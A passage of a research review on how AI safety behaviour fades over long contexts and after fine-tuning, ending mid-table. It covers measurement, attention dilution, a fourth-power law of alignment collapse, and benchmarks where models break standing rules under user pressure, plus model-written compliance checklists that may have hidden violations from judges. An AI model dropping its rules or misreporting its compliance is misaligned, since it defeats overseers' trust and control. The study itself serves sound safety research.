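# Whether AI safety behaviour fades over long contexts and continued training

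## What it means for safety behaviour to decay

The safety behaviour of a language model consists of refusing harmful requests, keeping to stated limits and avoiding harmful actions. The term refers only to what a model does, not to its motives. Some of this behaviour comes from training and is stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. The rest comes from written instructions, such as a company's rule that its assistant must never email outsiders, and lasts only while those instructions have an effect. Written instructions may have less effect as a conversation or task grows longer, and trained behaviour may weaken when somebody trains the model further. Researchers use words like "drift" and "decay" for both, although they have different causes and require different measurements to detect.

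### Context and training

Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A thousand tokens make roughly 750 words of English. A model produces one token at a time, each based on its whole context, which consists of the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents a user has pasted in and the results of any tool calls. The context window is the maximum length of this context.

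The system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation to set the model's role and rules. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* that people who rely on system prompts assume an instruction such as "Always reply in French" will apply as strongly to the last answer as to the first. An instruction meant to last this way is a standing rule. Agents are models that software runs in a loop so that they can search, edit files or send messages. Standing rules matter most for agents because an agent may take hundreds of actions under a single rule.

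Developers train a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of text, which gives it knowledge and fluency but little tendency to refuse anything. Developers then train it to be an assistant, and this stage usually includes safety training. The model learns from example answers that decline dangerous requests and help with ordinary ones, and from ratings of its own answers. By the end, it will refuse a request for a nerve-agent recipe even if its context contains no rule about nerve agents.

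Developers usually continue training a model after it has learned to refuse harmful requests. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer collects prompts with good answers, such as a hospital's discharge letters, and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. A common version, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, using a frozen copy of the starting model as the point of comparison. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the weights shift towards the attempts that earned a reward. If the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a passed software test, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A developer can use any of these methods to improve a model's mathematics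 without including any examples about weapons, and then nothing in the training directly rewards the earlier refusals.

### Attack success, over-refusal and KL divergence

The most common measure of trained safety behaviour is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, used 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories, so a model that complies with 44 requests scores 10%. Despite the word "attack", the requests need not involve any trickery. A model that refuses everything scores a perfect 0%, so careful evaluators also count over-refusals, which are refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. For example, a model over-refuses if it declines to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", a question about stopping a program,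 because of the word "kill".

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 99% of the time and complies 1% of the time, and after more training the figures are 90% and 10%. To get the divergence of the new distribution from the old, take each new probability, multiply it by the logarithm of new over old, and add up: 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.99) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.01), which is about 0.14. Identical distributions score zero. (With old and new swapped, the answer is 0.07, so it matters which one serves as the reference.)

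In reinforcement learning, developers use KL divergence to keep a model close to its starting point, by subtracting a penalty that grows as the model moves away. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, use it to compare a model's predictions with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, at every turn of a conversation. But KL divergence measures any change in predictions. If the two outcomes in the example had been "Sorry" and "I'm afraid" as the first words of a refusal, the same shift would have produced the same 0.14 with no loss of safety.

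### Decay in context and erosion in training

In-context decay occurs when a model becomes more likely to break a standing rule as its context grows, with its weights unchanged. Training-time erosion occurs when a model loses trained safety behaviour because someone updates its weights for another purpose. Fraser and colleagues saw erosion after tuning two small open models on general instruction data with no harmful content.

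Starting a fresh conversation is often enough to tell whether safety behaviour faded because of a long context or because further training changed the model's weights. If the context caused the failure, the model should follow the rule again when the rule is placed at the start of the new conversation. A model whose safety behaviour was eroded by training can fail on the first message, for any user, and will keep doing so until someone changes its weights again.

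In-context decay has at least three causes. The first is that the rule is still in the context but has less influence on the model's output. When a model produces a token, it divides a fixed amount of attention among all the earlier tokens, and the system prompt's share can shrink. Li and colleagues tracked this share in one part of an early open model, LLaMA2-7B. It stayed roughly level while the model was writing an answer but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. In a larger model of the same family, they found that instructions lost force within eight rounds of conversation. They proposed the link between the two findings only as a hypothesis, since they had shown a correlation between the drops in attention and obedience, not a cause. Instructions can lose force well before the context window is full. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context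 LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) reports failures in conversations that peaked at about 35,000 tokens, while the windows of frontier models hold 128,000 to a million.

Sometimes the model can recall the rule, but other pressures override it. For example, a user might keep asking for bolder ideas until the proposal exceeds its budget. The usual test is a restatement probe, a side question prompting the model to repeat its rules. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, found about 97% accuracy on such probes, even though many of the proposals broke the rules that the models had just restated. An accurate answer shows that the model hasn't forgotten the rules. It is less useful for telling whether other pressures overrode a rule or the model was giving it little weight, because a direct question draws attention back to text that may have had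 little influence while the model was writing.

The third cause is deletion. When a long task nearly fills the context window, software commonly replaces the older history with a summary, a step called compaction, and the summary may omit the rule. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) found no violations with the full history and violations in 30% of runs after compaction. Most of the increase came from company-specific policies that the models had not been trained to follow.

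### Why longer runs contain more violations

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of breaking its rule with each action, however long it runs. The chance of at least one violation is just under 10% over ten actions and about 63% (1 − 0.99^100) over 100. Long runs are therefore much more likely to include a violation than short ones, even though the agent is no worse at its last action than at its first. The increase comes entirely from having more opportunities to break the rule. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) makes the practical point that persistence gives a long-running model more opportunities to take unwanted actions.

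*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) describes this kind of process using a half-life, as physicists do for radioactive atoms. If an agent has a constant 1% chance of breaking a rule on each action, its half-life is 69 actions, the point by which half of all runs will contain a violation. The process is memoryless, so the chance of a violation on the next action is the same after 500 clean actions as it was at the start. Ord modelled failures on research-engineering tasks and measured task length by the time a human would need, but the same mathematics applies to broken rules.

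If an agent's violation rate rises steadily from 1% at its first action to 2% at its hundredth, its safety behaviour is decaying, and its chance of at least one violation over the hundred actions is about 78%. An agent with a constant rate of 1.5% has about the same chance, as does one whose rate falls steadily from 2% to 1%.

| Chance of a violation at each action | At least one violation in 100 actions | Average rate, first 10 actions | Average rate, last 10 actions |
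|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1% | 63% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Constant at 1.5% | 78% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Rises from 1% to 2% | 78% | about 1.05% | about 1.95% |
| Falls from 2% to 1% | 78% | about 1.95% | about 1.05% |

Only the per-step violation rate, the chance of breaking the rule at a given turn or action, distinguishes the last three rows. This rate is hard to measure when violations are rare. A thousand runs of the decaying agent would produce only about ten violations at the first action and twenty at the hundredth, so researchers have to pool neighbouring steps or run a great many trials.

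Per-run and per-step measures can show opposite trends on real data. In *SafeManip* (2026), a safety benchmark for robot control, the share of runs with any violation rose from 12% on the simplest tasks to 60% on long ones. Long tasks contained more contacts and placements, so there were more occasions for a violation. Exposure to unsafe states per triggering event (each occasion when a safety requirement applied) fell as tasks got longer. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of rule-following in 50-turn conversations, scores each turn separately and found that accuracy declined over the conversation, even when the model had only one rule to follow from the first turn onwards. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends reporting both step-level and whole-run figures, along with the number of steps to the first violation.

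Even a per-step rate misleads if the later steps are harder. To avoid this problem, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) tested the model Qwen3-8B on arithmetic chains of 24 and 48 steps, with the same first 24 steps in both. The model got those shared steps right in 697 of 800 short runs and 573 of 800 long ones. Arithmetic is very different from safety behaviour, but a researcher can use the same design to study safety by putting the same forbidden request early in one run and late in another, then comparing the responses.

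### What a measured rate of decay needs

A rate can be measured per turn, token, compaction or training step, and the choice can change the result. Gamage found that failures tracked the number of tokens in the context, while the number of turns had a negligible effect. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, argue for a stricter unit, the moments at which the agent could break the rule. If n is the number of those moments and the violation rate is never below ε, the chance of a violation is at least 1 − (1 − ε)^n, which is their version of the formula above. An agent that sends three emails in 200 turns has had three chances to break a rule about email.

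Measuring decay also requires a baseline, a measurement of the same model before the supposed cause has acted or without it. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) used a simulated trading firm to study goal drift, an agent's departure over time from the goal set in its instructions. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into shares that suit its goal when nobody pressures it, and 60% when news items and emails push the other way, its drift score is 0.2. They count any movement towards the goal as zero before averaging over runs, so random variation alone will lift the score slightly above zero. Chance also affects training experiments. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned one small model repeatedly, changing only the random seed, and after four passes through the data the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. A five-point gap between two single training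 runs would therefore be weak evidence of a real difference.

Studies most often neglect the requirement for a control of equal length without the suspected cause. Shen and colleagues had agents resume an earlier task that carried a safety rule, after either a short history or one of about 6,000 tokens, and either restated the rule when the task resumed or left it only in the history. With the long history and no restatement, GPT-5.5 finished the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs. The rate was 1.0% in each of the other three conditions, so neither a long history nor the lack of a restatement measurably raised it alone. To control for turn count, Kruthof ran conversations in which the user said only "Continue." Conversations with the same number of turns but with pressure to improve the proposal scored about a third of a point lower than these on a four-point scale of adherence.

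Such controls can show that length is not the main cause of the added failures. In Gamage's main experiment the extra tokens were descriptions of cloud-computing tools, and two of the twelve models were also tested with neutral padding instead. Failures rose with token count, but in those two models the content of the descriptions accounted for between 62% and 100% of the increase, even though the padding was somewhat longer.

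For training-time erosion, the equivalent is a training run of the same length on data that should teach the model nothing new. Fraser and colleagues had the smaller model answer the questions from their fine-tuning sets, then trained it on its own answers. Afterwards it complied with unsafe requests only slightly more than before, and far less than it did after the same amount of training on the sets' original answers.

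## Mathematical models of the rate of decay

An experiment on eight-turn conversations cannot show by itself what will happen at turn 80. Extrapolating requires a mathematical model of how safety behaviour fades, and researchers have proposed several that predict different curves. If later text dilutes a model's attention to a rule, the rule's influence should keep shrinking as the context grows. In a rival account, drift within a conversation rises and then levels off. For fine-tuning, a geometric argument predicts damage that is tiny at first and then accelerates. The other two accounts assume that the weights stay fixed, so this one does not conflict with them.

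### Attention dilution

Li and colleagues measured the drift before looking for a cause. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. One copy played the user and the other was the agent being tested. In one example, they told the agent always to reply in French and the simulated user to respond joyfully. After eight rounds, they went back to each point in the conversation, replaced the user's message with a fixed question, such as what a tourist does in London, and had the agent answer it. A short program scored each answer from 0 to 1, in the French example by estimating how likely the text was to be French. Because the question stayed the same, later rounds were no harder than earlier ones.

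The study used 100 system prompts covering languages, characters, answer formats, multiple-choice answers and memorised facts, and averaged the scores over 200 conversations between random pairs. LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its instructions less closely within eight rounds. GPT-3.5 did better, but its score still fell by 10%. The LLaMA agent also gradually adopted the simulated user's instructions, so it may have been imitating recent text as well as losing track of its own prompt. None of the five categories covers safety rules, and both models are now old.

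If a model spread its attention evenly over its context, a system prompt of P tokens followed by t more would receive a share of P/(P + t). A 100-token prompt would get half the attention after another 100 tokens, 10% after 900 and 1% after 9,900. This dilution would lower the share with every token, whoever wrote it, so it cannot explain why Li and colleagues saw the share fall in steps between turns.

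They offered a geometric explanation for the steps. A model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. The arrows for a system prompt point in broadly similar directions, forming a narrow cone. In a simplified model, they proved that text generated from the prompt stays close to that cone. A user's text can point elsewhere, which widens the cone, so the system prompt takes up a smaller share of it. The proof leaves out several components of a real model, including its normalisation layers. One of the results also treats the user's tokens as random arrows, and guarantees that they fill the whole space only once there are more than four times as many tokens as dimensions. LLaMA2-70B has 8,192 dimensions, so the guarantee would require about 33,000 tokens, eight times its context window. A companion result is more realistic because it requires only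 that the user's text adds new dimensions.

Li and colleagues' remedy, split-softmax, increases the model's attention to the system prompt without retraining. It raises the prompt's share of attention to a power k between 0 and 1, then scales down the other shares so that they all still add up to 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. Forcing a model's attention this way makes it worse at other things, so they also tracked its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. For the same loss on MMLU, split-softmax kept the agent at least as faithful to its prompt as either of two alternatives, one of which was repeating the system prompt before the user's messages. But repetition did better in the later turns, when attention to the original prompt should be weakest and a method for restoring it most useful.

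Two years later, Xiang (2026) tested this more directly in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*. Small models were given two different prompts followed by identical text, and Xiang measured how far apart their internal states remained. Since the text was the same, any remaining difference had to come from the prompts. In trained models, beyond the first layers, the difference shrank roughly as t^−α, where t is the length of the shared text and α is between about 0.55 and 0.7. At α = 0.6, ten times as much text leaves a quarter of the difference and a hundred times as much leaves 6%. Under this formula, the difference keeps shrinking toward zero, but more and more slowly. It shrank at about the same rate whether the prompts were two unrelated sentences or two sentences that differed by one word.

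Xiang also proved that the difference must eventually shrink at a rate close to 1/t if the model's internal activity meets certain conditions. For trained models, the constant in this bound is so large that the bound is uninformative at the lengths tested, which were up to about 2,000 tokens. The exponents therefore come from measurements on models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

To test whether dilution causes the fading, Xiang boosted attention to the prompt by the amount that uniform dilution would remove. In one deep layer of a trained 160-million-parameter model, α fell from 0.65 to 0.25. An equal boost to a stretch of text just after the prompt lowered α only to 0.53, so most of the effect came from attention to the prompt itself. Boosting attention to the prompt also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%.

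A boost of half that strength also changed behaviour. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with a system prompt telling it to answer only in French, kept entirely to French in 31% of its 2,048-token answers without the boost and 94% with it. In a model three times the size, the share rose from 84% to between 94% and 100%. A constant boost with the same average strength worked just as well in the larger model, so the improvement there came from the extra attention rather than from matching the dilution curve exactly.

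These results support the view that dilution weakens a prompt, but they don't fit well with the cone argument. In a preliminary run, Xiang found that a prompt faded about as fast when followed by the model's own text as when followed by human text. On Li and colleagues' account, the model's own text should weaken the prompt only a little. Neither study refutes the other, because one measured attention in a single part of a model and the other measured the prompt's trace in the model's internal states.

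A model can also keep following a rule after the trace fades, because its earlier output may show what the rule requires. A model that has answered in French for ten turns has ten turns of French to continue from. After 512 freely generated tokens, a simple classifier could still identify the prompt's language from the text alone, with 81% accuracy for one model and 84% for another, while smaller differences between prompts had become undetectable. An agent that obeys a rule against emailing outsiders leaves no comparable evidence of the rule in the text. Dilution may therefore matter more for prohibitions than for rules about style, although Xiang did not test any prohibitions.

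### A plateau

Dongre and colleagues challenged the assumption that drift keeps accumulating. Writing D_t for a model's KL divergence from GPT-4.1 at turn t, they asked how the change from one turn to the next depends on how much drift there already is, using a straight line:

ΔD = a + bD + noise

The constant a increases drift every turn. If b is negative, the term bD reduces drift, and the reduction grows as drift grows. The two terms cancel when a + bD = 0, so drift should settle around the equilibrium D* = −a/b.

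If a = 10.2 and b = −0.5, the equilibrium is 10.2/0.5 = 20.4. A model that starts with no drift reaches 10.2 after one turn, then 15.3, 17.9 and 19.1, halving the gap between its drift and the equilibrium each time. In general, each turn multiplies this gap by 1 + b. If b is −1, the gap closes in a single turn. If b is between −1 and −2, drift swings above and below the equilibrium by less each turn. If b is below −2, the swings grow each turn.

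The data came from two kinds of conversation. In one, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules (three bullet points, an academic tone, a word limit) while the user asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In the other, models played customers of a shop or an airline, each with a goal. Some runs included reminders of the original instructions. The fitted values for the two LLaMA models were as follows.

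| Model | Reminders | a | b | Equilibrium D* | Gap multiplied each turn by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No | 29.2 | −1.43 | 20.4 | −0.43 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | 42.9 | −2.44 | 17.6 | −1.44 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | No | 15.5 | −1.05 | 14.8 | −0.05 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Yes | 15.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 | −0.01 |

In the smaller model, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 with reminders, which Dongre and colleagues highlight as evidence that reminders lower the plateau. But the fitted slope with reminders is −2.44, and at that slope the equation has no stable plateau, so drift would swing ever more widely around 17.6. In the larger model, the estimated equilibrium rose slightly with reminders.

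The results from the simulated customers are better evidence that reminders help, because they are plain averages and do not depend on the fitted line. With reminders at turns 4 and 7, average divergence fell by 6% to 12% in all three models tested, and an LLM judge rated their replies as 16% to 27% better aligned with the customer's profile and goal.

A slope near −1 is also weak evidence that anything pulls drift back. If D were pure noise around an average of 15, with no connection between one turn and the next, the turn after an unusually high one would on average be lower by exactly the excess over 15. The fit would then give a slope of −1 and an "equilibrium" of 15. The larger LLaMA's slopes are almost exactly −1. Eight turns also give only seven changes to fit, and with so few points even a random walk, which has no tendency to return anywhere, will usually produce a negative slope.

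Divergence did not climb steeply within eight turns, but a slow climb could easily have gone undetected. For the larger LLaMA, individual turns scattered around the fitted line by about 4 units. A steady rise of 0.1 units per turn would add less than 1 unit over eight turns, too little to detect against that scatter, but over 200 turns it would add 20 units, more than doubling the drift.

The choice of reference can also hide drift. The reference model, GPT-4.1, read the same conversation history as the model under test, along with the original goal. If a long conversation made both models break a rule more often, say 10% of the time instead of 1%, the divergence between them would stay at zero. A flat D_t can therefore mean that neither model is drifting or that both are drifting together. For safety, a better measure would compare the model's behaviour late in a conversation with its behaviour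 in a fresh one.

### A fourth-power law for fine-tuning

Training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because the curvature of the training objective steers training towards changes in the weights that affect safety. They first show that a random change should do little damage if safety depends on only a small part of the model. The weights can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves that point. If only 100 directions out of a billion affect safety, a move in a random direction will put about one ten-millionth of its squared length into them, and refusals should survive. Since refusals often don't survive, something must steer training towards the sensitive directions.

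They define damage as the fall in the log-probability that a model gives to approved answers, such as refusals. They also assume that the model starts out matching those answers perfectly, though a weaker assumption would do. Damage is therefore lowest at the starting point and rises with the square of the distance from it. Moving a distance x in a direction with curvature λ causes damage of about ½λx².

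The argument needs three conditions, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A small number of directions are steep and the rest are almost flat, so only movement in the steep directions does much damage.
2. **Initial orthogonality.** At the start, the fine-tuning gradient, which determines the direction of each update, points almost entirely away from the steep directions. A check of the first update would suggest that the training is safe.
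3. **Curvature coupling.** As training moves the weights, the gradient turns, and it turns partly towards the steep directions. A number γ measures how strongly.

A model with two weights shows how these combine. Let x affect only the new task and y affect only safety, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x − cxy. Training starts at (0, 0), where increasing x lowers the loss but changing y does not. Once x has grown, increasing y lowers the loss too. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about ct²/2. With c = 0.1, y is 0.05 at t = 1, 0.2 at t = 2 and about 0.8 at t = 4. Damage is proportional to y², so it grows about sixteenfold each time t doubles.

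The general theorem has the same structure. Movement in the sensitive directions, weighted by their steepness, is at least γt²/2, minus a small term for any initial overlap and an error of order t³. Squaring this gives damage that grows at least as fast as t⁴ early in training, so doubling the early training time multiplies the lower bound by 16. The true damage may be greater. For example, if fine-tuning moves the model in the sensitive directions from the first step, the second condition fails and damage initially grows as t², which is faster than t⁴ early in training.

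The published proof has a gap at very small t. The valley formula is an approximation, and its error can be as large as the cube of the total distance moved. That distance grows in proportion to t, so the proof subtracts a term of order t³ from a bound of order t⁴. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴. Unless the error has a small coefficient, the resulting lower bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The law holds in the two-weight example, where the loss is exactly quadratic, but a general proof would need a tighter bound on the error.

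Springer and colleagues tested parts of the theory on two small models. They estimated the steepness of different directions from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated, as the first condition requires. They then fine-tuned the models on seven datasets, either updating all the weights or using LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only small added matrices. A judge model rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

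| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | LLaMA-3.2-3B, LoRA | LLaMA-3.2-3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Explicitly harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

For each fine-tuned model, Springer and colleagues also computed an overlap score, which measures how far the weights had moved in the steep directions. When all the weights were trainable, the score mostly separated the damaging datasets from the harmless ones. It missed one damaging dataset, a set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions that earlier researchers had selected because they tended to break safety. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that LoRA may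 shift the steep directions, or that a score that ignores curvature is too crude for it.

These experiments don't test the fourth-power relationship, because they compare models only before and after training. Testing it would require measuring damage at several points during one training run. The researchers also didn't measure γ, which they say would take too much compute to calculate at this scale. They describe degradation under their conditions as "structurally inevitable", but without γ we can't tell which real training runs meet those conditions. LLaMA-3.2-3B showed no measurable degradation after LoRA training on maths problems and on dialogue summaries.

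The theorem also holds only up to some time t₀, which the proof shows to exist but does not estimate. After t₀, damage could keep accelerating, level off as the fine-tuning loss reaches its minimum, or partly reverse. Fourth-power growth cannot continue indefinitely, since an attack success rate cannot exceed 100%.

The theorem assumes gradient flow, an idealised process in which the weights move continuously in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. In practice, developers take finite steps based on small random batches of data, usually with an optimiser such as Adam that rescales the step for each weight separately. After this rescaling, an update can point into the sensitive directions even when the gradient does not. In ordinary gradient descent, the theorem's training time t corresponds to the sum of the learning rates over all steps so far, rather than the number of steps. Many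 training runs begin with a warm-up in which the learning rate rises linearly from zero. During warm-up, t grows as the square of the step count, so t⁴ grows as its eighth power.

### Measurements that would tell the curves apart

Over a short range, these curves can all look alike. Suppose one unit of context or training adds 0.1 percentage points to a model's violation rate. The table shows the effect at longer lengths if safety declined steadily, approached a plateau (closing half the remaining gap with each unit) or followed a fourth-power law.

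| Length | Steady decline | Plateau | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 25.6 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Impossible (over 100) |

Doubling the interval between measurements is more efficient than spacing them evenly, because the curves separate with each doubling. Seven measurements at turns 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 cover a far wider range than seven at turns 1 to 7. Each doubling would double the added violations under a steady decline, multiply them by 16 under a fourth-power law, and eventually leave them unchanged on a plateau. A prompt that fades as Xiang measured would be the hardest to tell from a plateau, because both curves flatten and only very long runs would show that one is still changing.

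Long runs are also necessary because decay may not start immediately. *Instruction Capacity* (2026), which studied how well models follow lists of rules within a long answer, found that performance stayed level at first and then declined for words later in the answer. An experiment that ended before the decline would have found no decay.

Many researchers plot survival curves instead, which show the share of runs with no failure so far. Like any whole-run figure, this share gets worse as runs get longer, even if the failure rate per step is constant. The useful measure is therefore the failure rate at each step among runs that have not yet failed. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) estimated this rate in 84,540 runs of a game based on the marshmallow test, where an agent could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger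 one. About 6.2% of agents took the small reward at the start, and 17.6% had taken it by the end. Among agents still waiting, the average rate after the start was therefore 0.7% per step, well below the initial rate, whereas gradual decay would make the rate rise over time.

However, the failure rate can fall in pooled data even if no individual agent becomes more reliable. Bogdanov and colleagues pooled results from eight model families and 64 sets of conditions. If some combinations of model and conditions are more likely to fail than others, those fail first, and the failure rate among the remaining runs falls although no agent has changed. Analysing each model and set of conditions separately reduces this problem. Giving every run the same test at the same step, including runs that have already failed, also reduces it and shows whether a model recovers after breaking a rule.

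The decay may not follow a smooth curve. *One Battle After Another* (2025) found that, in conversations of up to 50 turns, models had their steepest losses at the same points, turns 4–5 and 11–12. An equation with a single rate of decay would average over these drops and misestimate the risk before and after them.

For fine-tuning, the equivalent experiment would save copies of a model at doubling intervals from the first few steps onwards, hold the learning rate constant, and repeat the run with several random seeds. The attack success rate is too coarse for the earliest copies, because at a rate of 0.1%, a test of 440 harmful requests would produce less than one compliant answer on average. The experiment could instead measure the probability that the model assigns to a refusal for each request, which shifts long before the model's answers do.

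## Experiments on rule-following in long conversations

Researchers test for in-context decay by giving a model a rule, keeping it in the context as the conversation grows, and checking whether the model still obeys it. Compaction can't explain a failure, because the rule is still there. But a longer conversation also contains more of the model's own replies and more requests from the user, and both affect obedience at least as much as length does.

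### Compliance over 50 turns

Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, built a benchmark called VerIFY from 28 instructions that a program can check. Thirteen concern style, such as starting every reply with "Indeed". Most of the other 15 forbid something, such as using the letter "y" or the password "green". The instruction came in the user's first message. The researchers then filled the conversation with trivia questions and answers, and put a test question at turn 10, 25 or 50. Half of the test questions invited a violation. For example, they asked a model what colour grass is when it had been told never to write "green".

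The researchers pasted the earlier replies into these conversations rather than having the models write them. They left the replies unedited, edited them so that every reply obeyed the rule, or edited them so that every reply broke it. The table shows the percentage of test answers that obeyed the rule at 10, 25 and 50 turns. Each percentage is based on 280 conversations.

| Model | Unedited replies | All replies obey | All replies disobey |
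|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 39 → 39 → 35 | 68 → 67 → 63 | 16 → 13 → 14 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70 → 66 → 56 | 77 → 68 → 64 | 55 → 48 → 43 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47 → 40 → 38 | 71 → 68 → 65 | 30 → 20 → 12 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63 → 53 → 49 | 83 → 82 → 78 | 59 → 31 → 16 |

Compliance fell as conversations got longer in nearly every case, but whether the earlier replies had followed the rule usually mattered more. At 50 turns, Llama 3 70B followed the rule 78% of the time when the earlier replies had followed it and 16% when they had broken it. The rule was the same in both cases, and the conversations were about equally long (under 5,000 tokens). The models seem to continue whatever pattern is already in the conversation.

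In some models, a single violation led to more. Robinette and colleagues planted one disobedient reply five turns before the end of an otherwise obedient conversation and let the model write the next four replies. At 50 turns, Gemma 2 27B obeyed on only 32% of test questions, half its rate after a fully obedient conversation. Llama 3 70B's rate hardly changed, at 76%.

The raw percentages also overstate how well the models obey prohibitions, because an answer can comply even if the rule had no effect. Most answers, for example, don't contain the word "green" anyway. With no instruction, Llama 3 70B satisfied the 15 security and alignment rules in 65% of 10-turn conversations and 63% of 50-turn ones. Stating the rule raised these figures to 78% and 68%, so its benefit shrank from 13 points in the shorter conversations to 5 in the longer ones. With 150 conversations per figure, the 5-point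 difference could be due to chance.

All four models are now old, and the rules came from the user instead of a system prompt.

### Research proposals under pressure

In DriftBench, the benchmark that Kruthof used to test recall, models write all of their own replies. Each of its 38 briefs describes a research project with five to eight hard constraints and a few banned moves. One brief is for a study of whether vaccine hesitancy predicts measles outbreaks in US counties. Its constraints include leaving out counties with fewer than 10,000 residents, and its banned moves include adding a simulation of how the disease spreads. Under the system prompt, the model must refuse any refinement that would break a constraint.

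Seven models worked on every brief under four conditions, usually twice each, giving 2,116 scored runs. In the single-shot condition, the user asks once for a complete proposal. The other three conditions have six turns, and the user asks for a final version in the last one. In the neutral condition, the user says only "Continue." between the first and last turns. In the pressure condition, the user instead asks for improvements, such as making the idea more novel or adding a component that would make the evidence harder to criticise. The checkpointed condition applies the same pressure but also prompts the model to reflect on the brief after turns 2 and 4.

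Two language models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, served as judges and scored the final proposals from the same runs on a scale from 0 to 4. A 4 means the proposal respects every constraint, a 3 means it stretches one or handles it ambiguously, and a 2 or less means it clearly breaks at least one. Kruthof's main measure, the "knows-but-violates" rate, is the share of pressure runs in which the model could restate at least 80% of its rules but its final proposal scored below 4.

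| Model | Below 4, Opus 4.6 judge | Below 4, GPT-5.4 judge | Rule clearly broken, Opus 4.6 judge | Rule clearly broken, GPT-5.4 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% | 1.4% | 41.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% | 2.6% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% | 0% | 31.6% |
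| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.4% | 96.1% | 26.3% | 47.4% |

Most runs labelled "knows-but-violates" are milder than the name suggests. With Opus as the judge, 91% of them scored exactly 3, meaning the proposal stretched a rule without clearly breaking it. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, about two-thirds scored 3.

Most proposals scored either 3 or 4, so a slightly stricter judge puts many of them below the threshold. GPT-5.4 scored the same proposals about half a point lower on average, which is why its rates are so much higher. The judges also disagree about which model is worst. But both gave lower average scores to proposals made under pressure than to single-shot proposals, with a drop from 3.77 to 3.45 under Opus and from 3.24 to 2.90 under GPT-5.4.

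The measure also counts mistakes that pressure did not cause. In one run on the measles brief, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote 1,000 residents instead of 10,000 in its first proposal, before the user had asked for any changes. It repeated the error to the end, although it gave the correct figure when asked to restate its rules after turn 5. The Opus judge gave the final proposal a 3. When Kruthof had Opus check each constraint separately, it marked the one on the number of residents as violated.

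### What human raters found

Four volunteers, including Kruthof, labelled each constraint as satisfied, stretched or violated in a sample of the proposals, with three raters for each proposal. Taking the middle label for each constraint, they found at least one outright violation in 30 of 109 runs. The published judge scores were 2 or lower in only five of those 30. They wrongly flagged just two of the other 79 runs, so a low score was good evidence of a violation but a high score was poor evidence of compliance. (Opus produced the published scores for every model except Sonnet, which GPT-5.4 scored.)

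The judge may have missed violations because it read the closing checklist in which each model declared its own compliance. Kruthof removed these checklists before the human raters saw the proposals. But the raters differed in strictness. In sets of 55 proposals, individual raters flagged between 15 and 86 violations, so the human percentages also depend on who did the rating.

### Pressure versus number of turns

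| Condition | Score below 4, published judge scores | At least one violation, human labels |
|---|---|---|
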